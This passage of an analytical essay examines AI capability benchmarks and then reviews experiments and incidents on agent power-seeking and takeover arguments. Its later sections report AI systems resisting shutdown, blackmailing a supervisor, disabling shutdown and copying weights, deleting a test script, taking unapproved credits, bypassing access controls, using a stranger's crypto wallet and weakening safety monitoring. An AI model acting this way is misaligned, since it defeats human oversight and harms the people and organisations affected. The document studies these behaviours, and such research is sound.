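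The 16-point gap does not measure an amount of capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals in both. Which model ranks higher also depends on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

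Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the general component explained about half the variance in the data behind the index. That is less than in Zhu's data, perhaps because Epoch's benchmarks range more widely, from video to computer games. A second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to complete tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch explains that Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that this work did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

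### Why the scores rise together

A common factor need not be a single mechanism inside the models. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity from the claim that one cause produces it, a distinction psychologists also make about people. Several other causes could produce the same regularity in models, beginning with the fact that the test-takers come from different years. Take four imaginary models:

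| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 10 | 30 |
| Older model B | 30 | 10 |
| Newer model C | 70 | 90 |
| Newer model D | 90 | 70 |

Within each generation, the better mathematician is the worse coder, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models it is 0.8.

Release date has a strong effect in real data too. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share of the variance common to the tests from 74.5% to about 60%, so much of the agreement between tests remains. Testing the same model at different effort settings may account for some of this remaining agreement, since more thinking can raise many scores at once.

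Size has a similar effect, because larger models usually do better at most things. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Kearns also adjusted scores on a leaderboard of open models for size, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, link about 40% of the variation in scores among more than 4,000 models to size. They also found that as models grow, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another, which is hard to explain if models have only one underlying ability.

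Krakauer suggests that the common factor may already be weakening. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after companies began training models to reason at length. As Krakauer acknowledges, the second figure comes from just four models, so it is too weak to count as evidence against Zhu's 79.4%.

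We still can't tell from a model's date and size what changes inside it as it improves. Epoch describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want many abilities and developers pay for all of them. For example, a company that doubles its budget might buy better training data for both mathematics and coding. Both scores would then rise even if training in one didn't improve the other.

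In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an idea about people that falls between these extremes. Each test may draw on a sample of many small, unrelated skills, with tests correlating because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 such skills and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 36, so their correlation will be about $36/60 = 0.6$. By the formula above, the first component of a set of 12 tests would account for about 63% of the variance, close to what Ilić and Gignac found, even though there is no general ability in this example.

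If Thomson's explanation is right, training that improves all 60 skills behind the first test equally also improves the second test's score by 60% as much, because that test uses 36 of the same skills. If the budget explanation is right, and scores rise together only because developers pay for every ability, the same training does not improve the second score. *Mutualism*, another theory from psychology, also allows gains to spread. It holds that abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier.

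Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser quotes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, argues for the deep view. He says language is a special task for a machine because predicting the next word in a text requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. A model that masters this task can then do things nobody trained it to do. People are different, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics.

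Epoch regards its second component as slight evidence for the contingent view, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. But that spending might also improve abilities it wasn't meant for. Claude's weakness in mathematics also didn't last. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This is consistent with either view, because the improvement could have come from general progress or from deliberate work on mathematics.

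Whether Chalmers's premise holds depends on which explanation is right. In a deep world, a system that improved only its own programming ability would also become better at strategy and persuasion. In a contingent world, somebody would have to train those abilities separately, so dangerous ones would be less likely to appear unexpectedly. This is only modestly reassuring, because some dangerous abilities are close to ones that companies want to sell. For example, finding security flaws is part of good software engineering, and a system that sells insurance well has learned something about persuasion.

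### Ten abilities

Language models' abilities can rise together and still be very uneven at any given time. Suppose the human level is 70 points in both mathematics and persuasion, and a series of models starts at 60 in mathematics and 20 in persuasion. If both scores rise by 10 points a year, their correlation is 1. But the models reach the human level in mathematics after one year and in persuasion after five, so for four years they match or exceed humans in mathematics while remaining below them in persuasion.

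The profiles of ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues published have gaps of this kind. Their tests score each ability out of 10 points and leave out physical skills.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
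| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The gains ranged from zero to seven points, with the largest in reasoning. The memory tests include remembering a user's corrections in later conversations and recalling the gist of a story. The retrieval score also accounts for invented facts, since a model that invents a fact has failed to retrieve a real one. The project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so later evidence about the gaps must come from other tests.

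In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor among 156 models and then tested ten models on tasks that clinicians use to assess patients. In one task, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people found this easy, but several models scored near zero on a harder version that used only pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 out of 1 when the pictures came with text that added no new information. On pattern puzzles, people did better with pictures, whereas the models did better with text.

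These failures are good examples of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, but some gaps close quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a test from March 2026, puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions. The system has to work out the goal and, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, apply what it learned on one level to the next. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with a human level of 100%.

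*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. Whether the model looked close to the human level or well short of it thus depended on the software around it. Anyone who counts poor memory as a protection against machines should therefore test the whole system people use, including its notes and files, because a company can add those much faster than it can train a new model.

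### Mathematics and freelance work

The contrast is now greatest between mathematics and ordinary professional work. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. OpenAI also announced that a more capable internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and that Astra had formalised and verified the proof. Yet Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the professional and computer-use tests in the same results as its FrontierMath score.

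The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with paid workers on 240 freelance projects worth \$144,000 in total, or \$600 each on average. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers. They include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

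When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced work at least as good as a freelancer's on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra can solve problems that most mathematicians could not, but its work fell short of the freelancer's on about four in five of these projects.

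In the summer results, the agents' success rate did not fall as the time a human needed for a job increased. The agents could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Ranking jobs by human effort would therefore put many of these in the wrong order of difficulty for a machine.

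Epoch tried a similar comparison on its own work, which includes planning research projects and graphic design. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that then led the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard for an employee. One explanation Hong and colleagues give is that most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade. If so, the test batteries in the factor analyses leave out much of the work that models do worst, and including it might make the common factor smaller.

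### Consequences for C2 and T1

These gaps do little to weaken C2, the premise that a system can tell which means serve its aims. Seeing that a shutdown on Wednesday prevents results on Friday takes a text description of the situation and some reasoning, and current models handle both well. A system that fails to find tokens in pictures of boxes can still make that inference. Poor memory matters more, since a system might forget a warning by the time it becomes relevant, but notes can help. The common factor adds some reason to expect C2 to become more secure as models improve, but this evidence is indirect because Zhu's twelve benchmarks don't test how well a model understands its own situation.

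The common factor gives more support to T1, the premise that a system's abilities exceed those of its opponents where it matters, because it makes dominance more common. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, about what Kearns found after adjusting for size. Then one of two systems dominates the other, scoring higher on every ability, in 40% of cases with four abilities and about 18% with ten. If the abilities were unrelated, the figures would be 12.5% and about 0.2%.

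But these correlations come from comparing models with one another, while T1 is about how machines compare with people and their tools. A rising general factor shows that a newer model is probably better than an older one at most things, but not which abilities have passed the human level. Current evidence also covers Bostrom's six strategic abilities unevenly. The Remote Labor Index bears on economic productivity and *TasteVal* on AI research, but Zhu's benchmarks contain no direct test of long-range strategy or of manipulating people. A defender of the takeover argument can infer that those abilities have kept up only by assuming that gains spread to them or that developers have trained them too.

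A critic who relies on present gaps also takes a risk, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. Evidence about how well AI systems check work is more useful to the critic. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading AI agent, and it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. One of GPT-5.5's architectural images came from an image generator, and a judge had to open the crude 3D model underneath to notice. A system that delegates work it can't do itself needs to catch such substitutions. Newer models may already be better at this, and a test of how well they check other people's work would be more informative about T1 than their position on a capability index.

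## Language-model agents: whether uneven systems pursue power or self-protection

If the convergence argument requires only a few of the abilities that people call intelligence, then current agents, despite their gaps, should already sometimes protect themselves or take resources they weren't given, at least when this helps with a task. Experiments and incidents from 2025 and 2026 can test this prediction.

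C4 is also a claim about what causes the behaviour, so observing the behaviour is not enough to establish it. Suppose a technician plans to switch off the agent's server on Wednesday, and the agent moves its job to another machine. It may have worked out that the shutdown would prevent Friday's results. Or it may be repeating a pattern from its training text, which contains many stories about machines that fight to stay alive. It may have misread which of two instructions takes priority. Training may also have rewarded finished jobs so consistently that the agent has a habit of working around obstacles. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they have different implications for what would make the behaviour rare.

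| Explanation | The behaviour should become rare when |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about means | it no longer helps with the task |
| Imitation of training text | the situation no longer resembles a familiar story |
| Ambiguous instructions | the instructions say clearly what takes priority |
| Habit rewarded in training | developers stop rewarding it |

An agent that reasons about how to achieve its goals may also obey a clear instruction to stop, if it gives instructions more weight than finishing the task. Obedience therefore shows that the agent has no overriding drive to stay on, but not that it failed to see that staying on would be useful.

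### Experiments on shutdown

Yufei He and colleagues (2025) built InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 written scenarios cover matters such as avoiding shutdown, self-replication, hacking and deception. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, reran the test on versions of the open model Qwen3, adding one of two short passages to the end of each prompt. One encouraged the model to avoid interruptions and keep control of the resources it needed, and the other forbade it to resist shutdown, copy itself or deceive anyone.

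The larger instruction-trained model proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 82% of its answers with the encouraging passage and 3% with the forbidding one. The rate fell from 73% to 4% for a version trained to reason at length, but only from 60% to 25% for the raw model, which had no training in following instructions. These figures show that the models can identify means such as avoiding shutdown, which gives some support to C2. They provide little evidence about C4, because Hoscilowicz reports no run that omits both passages, and a model that writes about resisting shutdown after reading encouragement to keep control may simply be following instructions.

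*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved a list of mathematics problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. Schlatter's team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

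Shutdown resistance depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if doing so interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Thorstad concludes little about catastrophe from these results, because the task involved no serious harm, there was only one study, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. However, GPT-5 and o3 also resisted about nine times in ten until the prompt told them not to. Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. But the same explanation is part of the convergence argument.

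A follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team helps separate the explanations. Three leading models stopped resisting when the prompt explained exactly how to comply. According to Thorstad, they also stopped when the prompt said they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, which should give an agent with a drive to survive a reason to resist. When the team asked models to shut down only after finishing the problems, they all complied. So the models resisted either to complete the task or because they misunderstood what they were being asked to do. Misunderstanding is a serious possibility, because the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle. Researchers could test this by stating clearly that the shutdown is real and varying only whether the remaining problems count towards the result. If a model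 resists mainly when they count, it is probably resisting as a means of completing the task.

An unfinished task doesn't explain every case of self-protection. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models that Anthropic tested still resorted to blackmail when nobody had given them a goal and the replacement system shared their priorities. Imitation of fiction is a more plausible explanation in those cases, since discovering an affair hours before a shutdown resembles the plot of a thriller. Anthropic could test this by placing the same facts among thousands of dull emails. If the models still noticed the facts but blackmailed much less often, the dramatic scenario was causing much of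 the blackmail.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026), reports that eight models also protected other AI systems without being asked. They introduced errors into their work, disabled shutdown processes and copied another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a different server. Fortune (2026) reports a suggestion that models may have learned this from human writing about protecting friends and strangers. In a replication, four models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI facing shutdown, which supports that explanation or at least counts against loyalty to AI in particular.

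This is better evidence about C1 than about C4. Saving a colleague doesn't help a model grade the colleague's work, so reasoning about the assigned task can't explain it. The models seem to have some aims that don't come from the task, perhaps including an aversion to harming others. Whether these aims last from one task to the next is a separate question.

### Ordinary work

The rates fall when researchers make the setting less dramatic. Elstner, summarising work with Mia Hopman and others from March 2026, describes four realistic settings in which agents could scheme to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals. Without special prompting they almost never did, and the only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Prompt passages written to encourage independence and devotion to a goal could produce high rates of scheming, but passages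 taken from the prompts of real products rarely did. Current agents therefore have the abilities such scheming requires but seldom use them unasked.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) reports a similar result for seven models in charge of a Linux server. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, such as setting up secure logins, and did this ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. An AI judge looked for actions beyond what the task required, such as giving itself lasting access or hiding its traces. The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40, or 1.4% of the total. After human review, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases look like confusion, since it had started tasks that were visible in the queue but not yet assigned. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini to seek power,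 the judge flagged all 40 runs, so the test does detect blatant cases.

In two of the conditions, the models read that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks in the plain condition and 7 of 700 with the threat alone. These counts are too small to show that the threat made power-seeking rarer, but there is no sign that it made power-seeking more common. This result counts against a strong survival drive. It counts less against C4, because an agent could avoid termination by doing its work. Claude Opus 4.6 did so when it saw that its pass rate was 69%. It went back to repair earlier failures and openly gave the threshold as its reason, an unobjectionable case of self-protection as a means.

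The models were much less cooperative when asked to stop. Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert mid-run, telling the model to abandon its task and quoting a code mentioned in the original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message instead. Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as user messages. They left these refusals out of the power-seeking scores, so the scores exclude the behaviour closest to resisting shutdown.

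The refusals may still have little to do with staying in operation. Developers train models to distrust messages that claim special authority, since attackers send such messages too, and this distrust would also lead to refusals. Researchers could test this by having the same alert ask the model to switch to another task of equal length. A model that refused to switch as often as it refused to stop would be showing suspicion of the alert, whereas a model that refused only to stop would be protecting its work or itself.

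The *SysAdmin* runs also show how a gap in ability can hide a tendency. Grok 4 Fast gave up on hard tasks after four or five attempts. It never opened the files containing the tests, so it never learned how to cheat on them, and it completed at most 43% of its tasks. GPT-5.2 completed up to 75%, but once deleted a test script it could not satisfy. Across all the models, the judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Some of that increase probably reflects confusion in long runs. But customers want persistent agents, so developers have reason to close this gap.

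### Whether usefulness makes the difference

The most informative experiment varied how useful a shortcut was. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks that a remote assistant might do. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can cut costs and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. In others, the shortcut is to tamper with a shutdown control or use an account with higher privileges. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of these runs, or 5.1%.

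| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, official route open, task critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Vague policy, official route open | 14 | 6.7% |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |

The last two conditions differ only in whether the shortcut helps with the task. Neither imitation nor ambiguity easily explains why agents took the shortcut so much more often when it helped. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and found a shortcut clearly directed at the task in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had already tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document stating the limits before it acted. Simply calling the task critical had no effect.

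This supports C2 and a modest form of C4, but a habit rewarded in training could also lead an agent to favor useful actions. An agent that has learned to try another tool whenever a job stalls will mostly try tools that look likely to finish the job. To distinguish such a habit from reasoning about consequences, researchers would need a shortcut unlike anything in training, whose use the agent could discover only by working out its consequences. An agent that has only the habit should miss this shortcut.

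Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In one run with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget. GPT-5.5, facing the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 is at least as capable as GLM-5.1, so the difference probably lies in what each model weighs against success. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, shortcuts fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18 when the agents had an official way to report that they were stuck. A policy reminder worked equally well.

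None of this shows convergence in Bostrom's sense, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recognise. Each task had its own goal and its own shortcut, whereas C3 is about very different goals that favour the same means. The formal results on convergence suggest a more direct experiment. Researchers could put one agent in one environment, give it control of its shutdown timer, and assign it a hundred unrelated goals, including some that shutting down would serve. If C4 is right, the agent would tamper with the timer for most goals but not for those that shutting down would serve. An agent that imitates stories about survival would tamper with it even for those goals.

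### Whether errors become more coherent

C1 requires aims that stay consistent over time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes. If the right answer is 10, a system that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A system that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

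They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3 on exam questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the less coherent its errors were. This pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so difficulty does not fully explain it. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

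Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the convergence argument is weaker for long projects, because an agent that drifts between aims has no stable reason to gather resources. But an agent can make erratic errors while keeping the same aim, just as a tired chess player blunders differently in every game while still trying to win.

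The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Nearly all of them had a right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They say that where it does, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. Copying could also make errors more alike, as it did when cheating spread between Vaid's agents. A better test for C1 would use long tasks with a known flaw in the reward, to see whether failures scatter or cluster around the flaw. Error correction can also make agents more consistent. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth, and a program that checked every step helped AI agents keep a very long project coherent when they wrote the computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Actions in the world are harder to average, since an agent can't send ten versions of the same email and average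 the results.

### OpenAI's disclosed incidents

OpenAI's disclosures concern agents that reached real systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026, most from May or June. In one, a government website blocked a model doing research, and the model got round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model that needed a payment to complete a test found and used somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an agent hacked Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June and opened both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) adds that the agent was working on a health research task. OpenAI has also reported that agents weakened its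 safety monitoring, which it said could be benign over-persistence.

Many of these agents were not yet products. The wallet case happened during testing, and six cases published in September arose in training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The cases show what such agents sometimes do but not how often, because OpenAI's list includes only misbehaviour and omits the number of normal runs. The controlled experiments are a better guide to frequency.

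The hospital, wallet and Medicare cases all fit a limited version of C4, because the agents gained access or money that nobody had given them in order to finish a job. In the hospital and wallet cases, the models questioned in their written reasoning whether they were acting ethically or had permission, and then went ahead. The model in the wallet case decided that the funds were effectively abandoned. Ambiguous instructions don't fully explain this behavior, since both models had noticed the problem. Imitation of stories also explains little, because few stories involve anything like downloading hospital statistics.

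The remaining explanations are rewarded habits and reasoning about means. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio favours habits. Forlini quotes an essay in which Bengio argues that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time. He was writing about the break-in at Hugging Face, but the hospital case also supports his argument, since the automated grader did not consistently flag what the model had done. But training can also reward reasoning, so a history of rewarded cheating does not rule out an agent that understands why the cheat works.

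OpenAI says it has since improved its grading. It could train otherwise similar models with the old and new graders and compare them on obstacles that neither grader had covered. A narrow habit would appear mainly on familiar obstacles. If the model trained with the old grader also found new ways around unfamiliar obstacles, its training would have taught it something more general and more worrying.

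### Evidence about takeover

The incidents provide much less evidence for T1 to T3 than they do about what agents try to do. An agent that got past a statistics website's controls can beat some defences, but T1 requires it to beat the opponents who would matter in a struggle for control. Paying for one test with a stranger's wallet is a very small step towards T2.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control. They graded the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. They rated both self-preservation and persuasion "weakly plausible", on narrow evidence. Persuasion would help a system turn ability into influence at T2. They called the evidence on autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself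 and keep the copies running, "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. This ability bears directly on T3 because it would make a system much harder to switch off.

The evidence on situational awareness, which C2 needs, was slightly negative on balance, partly because tests can't reliably distinguish a model's knowledge of itself from memorised text. None of the studies came close to showing how agents would behave in real use. Uuk and colleagues covered models only up to mid-2025, so their review can't be used to dismiss the agents in OpenAI's later cases.

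The most troubling evidence for T3 is how long people took to notice the incidents. All four cases that OpenAI added in October had happened in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. An agent with serious weaknesses could do a lot in two months to make up for them. But slow detection doesn't show that defenders can't stop an agent once they notice it. Once OpenAI knew, it cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. A case would support T3 only if the agent kept its access while defenders who knew about it were trying to take it away.
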